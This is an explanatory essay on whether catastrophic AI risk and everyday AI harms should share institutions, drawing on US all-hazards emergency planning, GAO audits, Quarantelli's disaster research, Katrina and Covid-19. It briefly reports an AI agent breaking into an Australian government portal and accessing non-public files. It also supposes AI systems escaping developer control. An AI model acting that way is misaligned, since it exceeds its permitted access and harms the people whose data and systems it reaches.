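# The shared-capacity argument for handling catastrophic AI risk together with everyday AI harms

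## All-hazards planning, everyday AI harms and catastrophic AI risk

Under the all-hazards approach to emergency management, a government prepares for every kind of emergency, from floods to chemical spills, with one set of plans, people and functions, and adds special provisions where a particular hazard needs them. The approach took hold in the United States in the late 1970s. Legislators, regulators and companies now face a similar choice about artificial intelligence (AI), which already causes frequent harms of limited size, such as fraud and discrimination, and which many researchers fear could also cause deaths on a very large scale. They can bundle the two kinds of harm, which means giving both to the same institution, process, staff or budget, or handle them separately.

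### From civil defence to all hazards

Until 1979 the US federal government split its emergency work among many agencies. One, in the Department of Defense, handled civil defence, which meant preparing the population for nuclear attack. Another, in the Department of Housing and Urban Development, handled disaster relief, and others handled fire prevention, flood insurance and the national stockpile. President Carter (1978), in *Federal Emergency Management Agency Message to the Congress*, proposed merging five of these agencies into the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

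Carter's main reason was that preparations for attack and preparations for disaster overlapped. Both needed communications, warning, evacuation and public education, so governments should develop and test these once and use them for both. FEMA would mostly coordinate resources that had other, routine uses. Carter wrote that there was "no need to develop a separate set of Federal skills and capabilities" for the rare occasions when catastrophe occurs. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli later took a conflicting view, that catastrophes differ in kind from disasters. Carter also expected to save $10 million to $15 million a year on offices and staff, and to cut about 300 jobs.

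The merger was incomplete even as planned. The Secretary of Defense and the National Security Council would oversee FEMA's civil defence work to keep it consistent with nuclear strategy. FEMA would plan for the consequences of a major terrorist attack, but the officials already responsible for responding to the attack itself would keep that job. In both cases Carter brought the work of coping with effects into FEMA and left some of the expertise about causes in other parts of government.

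The states supplied the wider framework. The National Governors' Association's *Comprehensive emergency management* (1979), a guide for governors and their aides, recommended that each state manage emergencies as one continuous process, from reducing the danger beforehand to rebuilding afterwards. Most states had not yet adopted this practice, so the guide's case histories had hypothetical outcomes. This is slightly at odds with Carter's remark that most state and local governments already worked on an "all hazard" basis, though Carter was speaking only of planning, preparedness and response. Civil defence money paid for the guide, which the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency had commissioned along with five other reports, according to the National Governors' Association's companion volume on terrorism. When the guide appeared in May 1979, that agency was being absorbed into FEMA, which Carter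 (1979) had created on 31 March in *Executive Order 12127*. Congress later wrote the principle into law. *42 U.S.C. 5195 and 5195a*, as amended in 1994, require the federal government to provide direction and assistance so that a preparedness system exists "for all hazards".

What this means for a town or a state is easiest to see in the plan it writes. In FEMA's *Guide for All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning* (1996), the agency reasoned that emergencies have very different causes but much the same effects. Earthquakes, floods and hurricanes can all force people from their homes, so a town can make one plan to shelter and feed them, with small adjustments for how fast each hazard strikes and how long it lasts. FEMA recommended a plan in layers:

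- A basic plan sets out the legal authority for emergency operations, the general concept of how they work and who is responsible for what.
- Functional annexes each cover one broad task. FEMA described eight core ones: direction and control, communications, warning, public information, evacuation, mass care, health and medical services, and resource management.
- Hazard-specific appendices add what a task requires in the face of a particular hazard, for instance how to warn people of a radiological release.
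- Procedures and checklists tell each organisation how to carry out its part.

The second layer covers the common functions, which are the tasks responders must perform whatever the hazard. FEMA preferred this design to a separate plan for each hazard because it avoids duplicated effort and because a plan built around tasks can work in an emergency that nobody foresaw. The second reason matters more for AI, where the hazards are new and change quickly. FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021) still describes a base plan with annexes.

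### The four phases

Emergency managers divide their work into four phases. The National Research Council's *Successful Response Starts with a Map* (2007) traces this scheme to the governors' work of 1979. Mitigation, which includes prevention, lowers the chance of a disaster or the damage it can do. Typical measures are setting building codes, buying out houses on floodplains and fastening bookshelves to the wall in earthquake country. Preparedness means getting ready for the risks that remain by assigning duties, buying equipment, training people and running exercises. Response is the urgent action taken once an emergency begins, such as warning, rescue and medical care. Recovery first restores power, water and transport, and then, over months or years, homes and the local economy.

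The all-hazards idea fits some of these phases better than others. FEMA's 1996 guide dealt mainly with response and the first part of recovery, and a writer in Domestic Preparedness, a trade publication, thought it ironic that the agency's preparedness directorate had issued guidance for response alone. The choice had some logic, because FEMA presented the all-hazard plan as a minimum from which a community could go on to mitigation "directed at specific hazards" or to specialised training and equipment. A shelter can take in people whatever drove them from home, but mitigation is often specific to one hazard. A levee, for example, does nothing in an earthquake. Preparedness falls in between, because it includes phone lists that are useful in any emergency as well as equipment, such as radiation detectors, that is useful in very few.

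The same unevenness is likely with AI. After an incident, somebody has to establish what happened, reach the company that runs the system, perhaps have it switched off, and tell the public. Much of that work could be similar whether the system had leaked medical records or helped to attack a power grid. Preventing the two events, however, looks like two different jobs. Evidence that emergency services share response functions is therefore weak evidence that AI regulators can share preventive ones.

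### Everyday AI harms and catastrophic AI risk

Everyday AI harms are frequent harms from AI in use, each limited in scale. For example, a fraudster might clone a woman's voice and ask her parents for money, or a teenager might use an image generator to make sexual pictures of a classmate without consent. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an international assessment of AI risk, lists such scams and intimate imagery among present abuses. Everyday harms also include discrimination, privacy breaches and unsafe advice. Together, these harms can be very large, and even one may be ruinous for the person affected.

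Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of mass death or comparable damage from AI, through misuse or loss of human control. For example, a small group might misuse a model by using its expert help to make and release a dangerous pathogen. An AI system might also escape its developer's restraints and disable the computers that hospitals and power stations depend on, though neither of these events has happened.

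How far apart these two classes lie depends on how one sorts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the assessment that CADE summarised, distinguishes risks that are already materialising, with documented harms, from others that remain uncertain but could be severe. Sorted in this way, by the state of the evidence, most everyday harms fall on one side and most catastrophic risks on the other. The same assessment also sorts risks by how they come about, and then the classes mix. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, its category of malicious use runs from ordinary crime to biological and chemical risks, and its category of malfunctions takes in both unreliable systems and possible loss of control. (A third category, of systemic risks such as effects on the labour market, does not map well onto either class.)

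FEMA warned in 1996 that a single entry in a list of hazards may cover very different causes, which call for different responses. For example, "flood" can mean a failed dam or a cloudburst, and "terrorism" can mean anything from a conventional bomb to a nuclear detonation. "AI risk" is a similarly broad label, so the fact that two harms both involve AI does not by itself show that the same people can deal with them.

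California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, sets a legal threshold for catastrophic risk. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. According to *SB 53* (2025), the bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will, in a single incident, play a substantial part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. People often shorten this to "50 deaths", as the committee did in its own synopsis, which leaves out the injuries. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

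Under this wording, the damage must come from a single incident, so a thousand unconnected frauds would not qualify even if together they cost more than $1 billion. The threshold is also far lower than the one disaster researchers use, since they reserve "catastrophe" for an event that disables most of a community, including its responders. A fire that kills more than 50 people in a crowded building, for example, can leave every hospital in the city working.

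Some cases fit neither class. In June 2026 an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) belonging to the AI company OpenAI broke into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. That harm is far less severe than mass death. OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, and *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) described officials as furious at the delay.

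That harm makes the break-in an everyday incident, something like a privacy breach. But what the agent did comes close to the unsupervised cyberattack in California's definition, without the deaths or the billion dollars in damage. If the same cause could one day produce a disaster, the incident was a precursor, meaning a minor incident or near miss that shares a cause with a possible catastrophe. A privacy regulator and an office concerned with loss of control would both have had reason to investigate it, and it is not obvious which should have gone first.

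### Functions, institutions, budgets and campaigns

Handling catastrophic AI risk and everyday AI harms "together" can mean four things. Organisations can share functions, as when two agencies use one form for incident reports. A government can make one institution responsible for both. It can fund work on both from one budget. Advocates for each cause can join in one political campaign.

FEMA's early history shows how easily the first three come apart. In 1983 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at how the new agency paid the states for emergency planning. The institution had existed for four years, but the money had stayed separate. In GAO's *Consolidation Of Federal Assistance Resources Will Enhance The Federal-State Emergency Management Effort*, the auditors counted 15 planning and preparedness programmes, worth more than $90 million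 that year, most of them narrowly defined. A state with a surplus in one programme could not move it to a closely related one that had run short. FEMA's rules kept planners on the nuclear attack programme from other duties, although one state official told the auditors that work on peacetime disasters would make them better at their own job. States even had reason to plan separately, programme by programme, for warning systems and shelters that could have served nearly every hazard. So the United States had bundled the institution without bundling the budget, and had lost some of the shared functions as a result. (Many states got round this by quietly ignoring the restrictions.)

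FEMA let two states pool their funds as a trial, and one began training all its staff to stand in for one another. GAO liked the results and recommended a merged programme. It also found that states had used their new freedom to divert resources from some federal objectives, and it told FEMA to strengthen its oversight. Such diversion is the usual objection to a common budget. Congress often attaches narrow conditions to a grant because states would otherwise spend the money on something else, and rare disasters are easy to neglect. The National Research Council observed that "more obvious and immediately pressing" public services readily displace disaster preparedness, and that specialised capabilities are especially vulnerable to cuts.

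With AI, money could shift in either direction. Government staff hired to work on catastrophic risk could end up spending their time on daily complaints about present harms. Fear of catastrophe could also draw attention and funds away from people whom AI systems are harming now.

The question here concerns functions, institutions and budgets rather than campaigns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that civil society organisations, labour groups, AI safety groups and the AI company Anthropic all supported SB 53, a bill whose main duties concern only catastrophic risk. Evidently, people with different worries can campaign together for a law that addresses only some of those worries, but their success is weak evidence about whether one office could handle both everyday harms and catastrophic risk.

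### The two positions

The shared-capacity argument is that governments and companies should handle everyday AI harms and catastrophic AI risk together because both require largely the same capacities, such as detecting incidents, testing models and coordinating a response. Its supporters expect a joint organisation to cost less than two separate ones and to maintain its skills by using them daily.

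Supporters of the distinct-capacity view hold that managing catastrophic risk requires some capacities that organisations don't build or maintain by working on everyday harms. They argue that an organisation could handle thousands of ordinary cases well and still be unprepared for a catastrophic one.

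## The case that most hazards need the same functions

The theory behind all-hazards planning comes from sociologists who studied how communities cope with disasters. In *Ten Criteria for Evaluating the Management of Community Disasters*, Quarantelli (1996) returned to a distinction he had drawn in the 1970s with his colleagues Russell Dynes and Gary Kreps, between demands that come from the hazard and demands that come from the effort to respond. A flood requires sandbags, and a chemical leak requires someone who can identify the chemical and wash it off people. These are hazard-generated demands, which Quarantelli called "agent generated". Response-generated demands arise when, for example, a fire brigade, three hospitals and a bus company respond to one emergency. They have to mobilise staff, pass on information, divide the work and settle who is in charge, whether the emergency is a flood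 or a chemical leak. Quarantelli argued that response-generated demands arise in every disaster, so a community can prepare for them without knowing what will strike it.

He also collected ten generic functions from the work of Kreps and another disaster researcher, Ronald Perry. They are warning, evacuation, sheltering, emergency medical care, search and rescue, protecting property, mobilising personnel and resources, assessing damage, coordinating the response, and restoring essential public services. The response itself creates some of these needs, such as coordination, but others depend on the hazard. Search and rescue, for example, is necessary only if the hazard traps people, which a heatwave does not. "Generic" therefore has to mean that a function recurs across many hazards, not that every disaster requires it.

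Evacuating a town for a flood takes much the same work as evacuating it for a leak at a nearby nuclear power station. In both cases officials must decide which streets to clear, tell the residents, keep traffic moving, send buses for people without cars, empty the hospital and open shelters elsewhere. Police must guard the empty houses. A town that has done this for a flood already has the bus contracts, phone lists and practised staff it would need for a leak.

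Flood and reactor evacuations differ mostly in the judgement needed to direct them. Before a flood, an elevation map shows roughly which streets will go under, and some residents may only need to move upstairs. After a leak, the danger area depends on the wind and on what the reactor is releasing, so an emergency manager who knew nothing about radiation could organise the buses well and still send them the wrong way. Residents can't see radiation, and those who leave at the wrong moment may be worse off than if they had stayed indoors with the windows shut. Shelter staff must check new arrivals for contamination. Before anybody goes home, specialists must measure the ground, and they may find it unsafe for years.

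### The 2005 count

The best available count of the functions that hazards share comes from GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US federal government was paying states and towns to prepare for terrorism, and two members of a House subcommittee asked GAO how far the new preparations covered other emergencies.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) derived a set of 36 capabilities from 15 scenarios written by the President's Homeland Security Council, including a nuclear bomb, a nerve gas attack, a major earthquake and an influenza pandemic. DHS listed the tasks each scenario would require and, with help from federal, state and local responders, removed the duplicates, which left more than 1,600 tasks. It then picked out about 300 critical ones, mainly those that save lives, prevent serious injuries or limit major damage to property. Together,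 the 36 capabilities covered these critical tasks. For example, immunising people is a critical task in the pandemic scenario and belongs to a capability called mass prophylaxis, which means getting preventive treatment to everyone affected in time.

DHS officials told GAO that responders would have to perform about 80 percent of the necessary tasks whatever the scenario. GAO's auditors then read DHS's definition of each of the 36 capabilities and judged whether it applied only to terrorist attacks or also to natural and accidental disasters. They concluded that 30 applied to all three, and DHS agreed.

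| Area of work | Capabilities | Common to attacks and other disasters | Specific to terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas (communications, planning) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Prevention | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Protection | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Response | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Recovery | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 30 | 6 |

The five prevention capabilities are detecting dangerous materials, investigating terrorists, and collecting, sharing and analysing intelligence. GAO explained that people plan attacks, so the police can sometimes learn of one and stop it, but nobody knows how to stop an earthquake. Drawing on the researchers Zhuang and Bier, Gregory (2015) adds in *Reassessing the Effectiveness of All-Hazards Planning in Emergency Management* that attackers, unlike natural hazards, can change their strategy once they see where the defences are.

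The sixth capability classified as specific to terrorism was protecting critical infrastructure from attack, but GAO had doubts about that classification. Many of the tasks involved are ordinary mitigation. Shatterproof glass, for example, protects people from storms as well as bombs.

The auditors cited an expert who described the response at the Pentagon on September 11 as five familiar jobs done at once: dealing with a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and a crowd. After the attack on the World Trade Center, about 15 times as many uninjured people sought medical treatment as people who had inhaled smoke. A public health official expected the same rush in a disease outbreak, from healthy people who mistook common symptoms for the infection. Hospitals therefore need a way to separate people who are sick or hurt from those who are only worried in both kinds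 of emergency.

Responders have also used the same command system for different hazards. The incident command system, a set of rules for running an emergency, came out of wildland firefighting in California, and DHS based its national system partly on it. Gregory described its main elements as standard job descriptions, common names for equipment and a chain of command that leads to one commander. Twelve officials told GAO that they had long used it for many kinds of emergency. This is good evidence for Quarantelli's claim about response-generated demands, at least as it applies to who gives the orders. Gregory also pointed out that under this system, a single commander who doesn't understand the hazard can paralyse everyone below.

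GAO interviewed state officials and 69 local departments in ten states. Of the departments that answered each question, 37 of 54 said terrorism was similar to other disasters for response, and 31 of 51 said the same for recovery, while 29 of 52 said it was different for prevention. These majorities are consistent with GAO's count of common capabilities, but they are much less lopsided. GAO had classed every response capability and no prevention capability as common, yet 17 of the 54 departments did not call response similar and 23 of the 52 did not call prevention different. GAO had not chosen the departments at random, and it warned against generalising from them.

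### How far to trust the count

GAO put a capability in the common group if it had some use outside terrorism, which is an easy test to pass. Bomb disposal passed because police squads do it routinely, and quarantine passed because epidemics also occur naturally. Neither is likely to help much after an earthquake. GAO's list of similar events pairs bombings with explosions, sabotaged dams with floods, and biological terrorism with epidemics. These pairs suggest that responders do much the same work whether or not an event was deliberate, but they don't show that a flood and an epidemic need the same work. DHS's figure of 80 percent bears more directly on that claim, but GAO took it from DHS officials and did not calculate it independently.

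Broad definitions also raise the overlap. DHS defined its capabilities by the outcome it wanted, and one of them covered both weapons of mass destruction and ordinary hazardous materials. GAO concluded that this was "by definition an all-hazards capability". If DHS had listed nerve gas and spilled solvent separately, there would have been another capability specific to terrorism. Defenders can answer that the breadth was deliberate, since DHS wanted each town to decide how to reach the outcome, and FEMA's layered design puts the details for each hazard in an appendix. A better answer is that if broad wording had produced the overlap, it should shrink for smaller units, yet it is almost the same for tasks (about 80 percent) as for capabilities (83 percent). That answer works only if the tasks were specific, and some were not. One of the critical tasks in the pandemic scenario was to direct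 and control the release of information to the public.

Twelve of the 15 scenarios were attacks, and eight of those were chemical or biological. Some state and local officials doubted that these were plausible enough to plan around. DHS replied that the scenarios were meant to cover the full range of demands on responders with as few scenarios as possible, not to predict events or rank risks. The Council had left out floods and industrial accidents because responders already handled them well or because they would call for nothing new.

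The bias probably works in both directions. Similar scenarios share more tasks, which would push the 80 percent up. But a list based mainly on attacks will also include more capabilities that only attacks require, which would push the 30 of 36 down. Planners who started from earthquakes and floods probably wouldn't have included five kinds of counterterrorism.

A larger gap is that DHS meant all 15 scenarios to be catastrophic, so the count compares very large emergencies only with each other. It doesn't show whether dealing with house fires every day prepares a fire service for the destruction of a city. That comparison between small and large emergencies matters more for the bundling of AI risks.

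The count also gives every capability equal weight, so managing volunteers and donations matters as much as analysing the intelligence that might stop an attack. More than half of the 36 capabilities concern response, where the overlap was complete, so the total depends heavily on how finely DHS divided that area. If prevention, protection, response and recovery each had equal weight, the common share would fall from 83 percent to 70 percent. Defenders can point out that DHS did weigh importance when it cut 1,600 tasks to 300. DHS guidance also named seven urgent national priorities, and GAO found that all but one, detecting and responding to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, applied to hazards generally. This is a fair reply for response and recovery, but it does little to answer anyone who thinks prevention matters most.

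GAO acknowledged that an attack may require responders to use more of the capabilities at the same time, or may call for more people and a wider variety of specialists. Twelve departments named radiological and biological attacks among the events for which they were least prepared. GAO answered that no town has to own every capability, because it can draw on its neighbours, the federal government and private companies. That depends on arrangements made beforehand, which GAO had found lacking in the region around Washington, DC, where officials had no regional method for planning the use of 15 of the 16 funding sources examined. It also assumes that the neighbours are still able to help, which Hurricane Katrina tested within weeks of the report's release.

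### Who wanted equipment for every hazard

GAO's study also includes figures relevant to the worry that preparing for rare catastrophes draws money away from more common troubles. In the 2005 fiscal year, Congress gave almost $2.4 billion to the three largest grant programmes for responders, all aimed at terrorism, and about $960 million to programmes for all hazards. The largest terrorism programme had grown from about $109 million in 2001 to almost $1.1 billion, while all-hazards funding had grown more slowly.

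Many responders disliked the balance. Of 39 departments that answered a question about DHS's training, exercises and grants, 31 disagreed that these programs focused on all hazards. Officials in ten departments said they were much more likely to face hurricanes, floods or wildfires than an attack with weapons of mass destruction. They preferred equipment with more than one use. One official wanted to keep equipment from "rotting on the shelf", and others said staff would stay proficient with counterterrorism equipment if they used it on everyday calls. DHS agreed to allow such uses within the terrorism grants and said its rules had always permitted them.

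These officials made the shared-capacity argument from experience, and their point about practice is plausible. They also had an interest in federal money with fewer conditions. Nobody could check whether daily use had prepared responders for an attack, because there were no comparable performance standards for responders and GAO found it difficult to tell what the grants had achieved.

### The US government's turn against "all hazards"

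Twenty years later the White House decided to abandon the approach. On 18 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*. In it he told his national security adviser to review policy on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and to recommend a shift "from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed approach". He also asked for preparedness and response policies to move away from the all-hazards approach. One of the policies under review was the 2003 directive that had ordered DHS to build a single system for managing every kind of incident.

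In the order, Trump also criticised the federal government for organising preparedness through "overlapping and overbroad 'functions'", and he gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to propose changes. His stated reason was that state and local governments and individuals needed to understand the federal role better. He did not argue that different hazards need different functions, so the order is not evidence against Quarantelli or the GAO count.

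The order does not define "risk-informed", but its plan for a National Risk Register suggests what the term means. Officials were to identify and quantify natural and malicious risks to infrastructure, and the figures would then guide federal budgets and investment by states and companies. This is a method for deciding where to spend money, while all-hazards planning is mainly a method for organising people, and a government can use both. GAO wanted both in 2005, when it found that DHS's policies supported an all-hazards approach but complained that the department still had no solid, risk-based way to allocate its grants. Under President Biden, the White House (2024) also combined the two in a memorandum on infrastructure, which required a "risk-based approach" with assessments that considered all threats and hazards. Trump's order put that memorandum under review.

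In infrastructure policy, "all hazards" also refers to which dangers deserve attention. The Congressional Research Service (2024) described how a 2013 directive moved from a focus on counterterrorism to an "all-hazards environment" that included natural hazards. Dropping the phrase in this sense could change the list of dangers without changing how anyone responds to them.

Trump had asked for a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days. He issued it on 23 June 2026, about a year late, according to the White House's *Presidential Message on National Preparedness Month* (2026). In the *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), the White House declared that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility". It pointed to the rising cost of disasters to taxpayers and complained that institutions had designed the approach for "isolated emergencies rather than systemic disruption".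 The second complaint is close to the distinct-capacity view, but the White House did not identify any function that had failed or any new one that systemic disruption would require. Its proposed remedies include early warning, communication with the public, faster decisions and mutual assistance, most of which would fit on Quarantelli's list.

The strategy would change the division of labour more. States would pay for and manage the smaller, predictable emergencies, and the federal government would concentrate on events that no state can handle alone, though states would still respond first to both. The administration also wanted risk estimates based on "realistic assessments" instead of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". DHS had made nearly the opposite choice in 2005, when it selected scenarios by their consequences because nobody could estimate the chance of a terrorist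 attack with much confidence. A register that requires a probability for each entry may work well for floods but poorly for anything that has never happened. Officials were supposed to develop the register by November 2025, but in the strategy the administration still described it as something to be implemented.

Other parts of the government have kept the older all-hazards language. A council Trump appointed to review FEMA approved its final report on 7 May 2026, less than two months before the strategy came out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly in FEMA Review* noted that the council reaffirmed FEMA's mission of protecting the nation "from all hazards" but also recommended that the agency implement the resilience strategy. The main proposals, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) summarised them, concern staffing, flood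 insurance and the terms on which states receive disaster aid, and several would probably need new legislation. Dropping the all-hazards wording would also need legislation, because Congress wrote it into law and a president cannot repeal a law by executive order.

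## The case that catastrophes need different capacities

GAO's count did not show whether handling small emergencies prepares anyone for a huge one, and Quarantelli doubted that it does. His doubt is consistent with his work on common functions, in which he compared different hazards rather than events of different sizes.

### From emergency to disaster

*Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena* (Quarantelli, 2000) sorts events into the three classes in its title. In an everyday emergency, such as a car crash, local services follow their usual routine. Early researchers sometimes met emergency managers who thought a disaster was just a very large traffic accident, but fieldwork slowly persuaded most of them otherwise.

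In a disaster, organisations have to work with many others they don't know. Nearly 350 organisations came to the site of one factory fire in Canada, including 31 fire departments and 27 federal government bodies. Each organisation loses some independence, because it may have to take orders from a newly formed group. Hospitals give each patient less care than usual and spend more effort on distributing patients fairly among the available beds. Officials take over private vehicles and buildings without the normal procedures.

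Firefighters get little practice at any of this by putting out house fires. The shared-capacity argument therefore has some difficulty even with disasters, and Quarantelli regarded catastrophes as a further jump beyond those.

### Six differences between disasters and catastrophes

Quarantelli explained the jump from disaster to catastrophe most fully in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters* (2006), an essay on Hurricane Katrina for the Social Science Research Council. The first difference he described is that a catastrophe destroys or heavily damages most of a community's buildings. Hurricane Hugo did this to more than 90 percent of the homes on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands. The 1985 Mexico City earthquake was a major disaster, but the city lost less than 2 percent of its housing. People who lost their homes in Mexico City moved in with friends and relatives, but on St. Croix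 the friends and relatives had usually lost theirs too. A catastrophe also damages the buildings that emergency responders work from. Hurricane Andrew wrecked many police stations, fire stations and medical centres in southern Florida.

The share of a community that is lost matters here, rather than the total. Quarantelli pointed out that losing 50 homes might not even be a disaster in a large city but would be catastrophic for a small village.

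Local officials also can't do their usual jobs, sometimes for a long time. The 2004 tsunami killed practically all the medical staff in some Indonesian towns. After Hurricane Andrew, many social workers were unhurt but couldn't reach the people they served. Outsiders then have to take over much of the leadership. Friction between them and the locals is only occasional in ordinary disasters, but it can become a serious problem in catastrophes.

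In a catastrophe, neighbouring communities can't help because the same event has struck them. Quarantelli's examples were typhoons in the Philippines and the area around Chernobyl after the nuclear accident. Neighbours may even compete for the supplies that arrive from further away.

In a catastrophe, most everyday services stop or run badly short at the same time, including schools, workplaces, power, water, telephones and transport. By contrast, 12,000 people went to the horse races as usual on the afternoon of the 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles.

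The last two differences concern the media and politics. National media cover a catastrophe for longer than a disaster and check their reports less carefully, partly because local outlets are out of action, so rumours spread further. Top national officials have to get directly involved, whereas in a disaster a symbolic visit is often enough. Catastrophes also expose divisions of race and class, along with weaknesses in the responding agencies, and politicians can exploit both.

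Quarantelli's 2000 paper listed only the four physical and organisational differences, which remove things that responders rely on. The two he added after Katrina make a response harder, particularly informing the public, but they don't remove any of those things. A plan that lists "shelter" as a common function assumes that a school is still standing, that someone is alive and reachable to open it, that it has water, and that the next town can send beds. In a catastrophe, all of these assumptions may fail together.

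They need not all fail, however. A tornado in Xenia destroyed 39 percent of the homes, severely damaged another 19 percent, and mostly stopped ordinary life for days. But a tornado's path is narrow, and towns a few miles away usually escape. Quarantelli did not specify how many of the differences an event must show to count as a catastrophe. His "qualitative jump" looks more like several differences of degree that often, but not always, increase together.

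### What Quarantelli conceded

He thought that individuals still behave in a catastrophe much as they do in a disaster, and generally well. They seldom panic, families evacuate together, and neighbours help one another. Even after the catastrophic earthquake in Armenia, survivors did most of the search and rescue. Planners can therefore expect the public to be useful in both kinds of event.

Katrina led him to revise one part of this, his expectation in 2000 that looting would be as rare in catastrophes as in disasters. In the SSRC essay he accepted that looting had occurred in New Orleans, but insisted that helpful behaviour was by far the norm and that the media had suggested the opposite.

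The differences are larger for organisations than for individuals, and largest for whole societies. In a catastrophe, organisations take longer to work out what is wrong, pass on poorer information and find it much harder to coordinate. Quarantelli thought the incident command system, which many of GAO's officials had praised, was "a dubious arrangement even for disasters" and even less suitable for catastrophes. He believed in common functions, but that did not require him to support a single chain of command.

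He also conceded that the principles of disaster planning are "not necessarily invalid" for catastrophes. Plans for either should stay as close as possible to everyday ways of working, because people respond better when their tasks are familiar. He thought planning from the ground up, already good practice for disasters, was even better for catastrophes. He admitted that researchers had not yet established which differences between disasters and catastrophes matter most.

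These concessions help the shared-capacity argument a good deal. If people perform best when they do familiar things, an organisation that only waits for a catastrophe is poorly prepared, because none of its work is familiar. Quarantelli cautioned that catastrophes also demand far more improvisation, since they bring more surprises. He wanted responders to start from their ordinary habits and drop them when necessary, which is sensible advice but hard to build into an organisation's structure.

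### Three meanings of "different capacities"

When someone claims that catastrophes need different capacities, the claim can mean any of three things:

- Surge capacity is more of the same function. A hospital that treats a few burns a week has to treat hundreds in a day.
- Backup capacity is the ability to perform the same function without its usual base. The hospital has to treat burns with its wards flooded, its power off and half its nurses missing.
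- A new function has no everyday counterpart. After a nuclear explosion, somebody must decide which towns people can live in again, and no hospital or town hall does that in ordinary times.

The shared-capacity argument applies differently to surge capacity, backup capacity and new functions. An organisation that needs surge capacity already has the skill and lacks only people and supplies. One that needs backup capacity also has the skill, but its daily work won't show whether it could manage without its building or telephones. Daily work may provide no practice for a new function.

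Most of Quarantelli's evidence concerns backup capacity, so it supports a narrower claim than "catastrophes are different." Supporters of the all-hazards approach can accept much of it and still keep their list of common functions.

### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast in August 2005 and flooded 80 percent of New Orleans. Responders needed surge capacity because there were far more people to rescue and house than after an ordinary hurricane. GAO's advice to borrow from neighbours would have been sound if a lack of surge capacity had been the only problem.

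But the flood also forced many important organisations out of their workplaces. Most of the city's high-rise buildings survived almost intact, but nobody could use them because the basements and ground floors were flooded and the power was off. By some accounts, only about two-thirds of police officers reported for duty and stayed. Local mental health and welfare agencies stopped working. The small cities of southern Mississippi would normally have expected help from New Orleans, the area's big city, but none came.

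Responders in this position can use their usual rescue methods, but they also need boats, fuel and radios stored where the water can't reach, and agreements with places far enough away to have stayed dry. Everyday work does little to build such reserves and can even hide the lack of them, since a radio system with its generator in a basement works well until the basement floods.

New functions are harder to find in Katrina. The best candidate is replacing a city's leadership with outsiders, which nobody practises in an ordinary year. Quarantelli also stressed that many decisions were made independently, as when hospitals evacuated and hotels made their own preparations. He thought central control over so many separate decisions was unrealistic. If he was right, a special command for catastrophes would have struggled as much as the usual one did.

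He put part of the blame on how the government had arranged its agencies. FEMA had become a subordinate part of DHS, and some disaster researchers had been predicting trouble for at least three years. FEMA still had considerable expertise in its lower professional ranks, but these people could not make up for its badly organised link to DHS. An agency can thus have many of the right capacities and still fail because of its place in government. This matters for proposals to handle two kinds of AI risk in one organisation, although the failure of FEMA's particular arrangement does not show that every merger fails.

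Katrina is a useful illustration of Quarantelli's theory but a weaker test of it. He had defended the distinction for decades and called the hurricane an almost textbook case of a catastrophe. He also wrote before the systematic studies appeared, described parts of his account as educated guesses, and took the police figure from anecdotes. The flooding of the city and the lack of help from New Orleans are much firmer evidence, and they are enough to show that neighbours can't always provide backup.

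### Covid-19 as a harder case

The Covid-19 pandemic fits the theory less well because it didn't destroy buildings. *Not All Disasters Are Disasters* (Savitt and Montano, 2026) describes the pandemic in the United States as closer to a catastrophe than to a disaster, with important exceptions. Local leaders mostly stayed in place, and the response lasted for years, which gave agencies a chance to learn from one wave before the next.

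Mutual aid, however, broke down more completely than in any hurricane. For the first time, every state and local emergency management agency was responding at once, so the usual outside help never came. Maryland's governor had the National Guard protect the state's medical supplies, fearing that the federal government would take them.

Savitt and Montano also report that incident command fell short, partly because some agencies had not trained in it or did not agree to use it. They blame poor communication on old divisions between public health and emergency management. Those failures suggest a need for more shared training, even though the event was close to a catastrophe.

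The United Kingdom provides more detailed evidence. In 2019 many people at home and abroad considered it one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

The government's 2019 risk assessment contained two scenarios for infectious disease: an influenza pandemic that would make half the population ill and kill 820,000 people, and a new disease that would kill about 200. Planners assumed that contact tracing would control the smaller outbreak. They assumed that influenza would spread whatever anyone did, and they prepared mainly to cope with the sick and the dead. Covid-19 fell between the two scenarios, with the official count of deaths involving the disease passing 225,000 by June 2023.

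The lack of a system to test, trace and isolate people was mostly a failure of surge capacity. Health officials already used these methods against rare and dangerous infections, but nobody had prepared to use them on millions of people. The planners for rare infections worked separately from those for pandemics. Emma Reed, who ran emergency preparedness at the health department from 2018, told the inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her. Hallett argued that if officials had considered the two programmes together, the existing system for rare infections could have been ready to expand.

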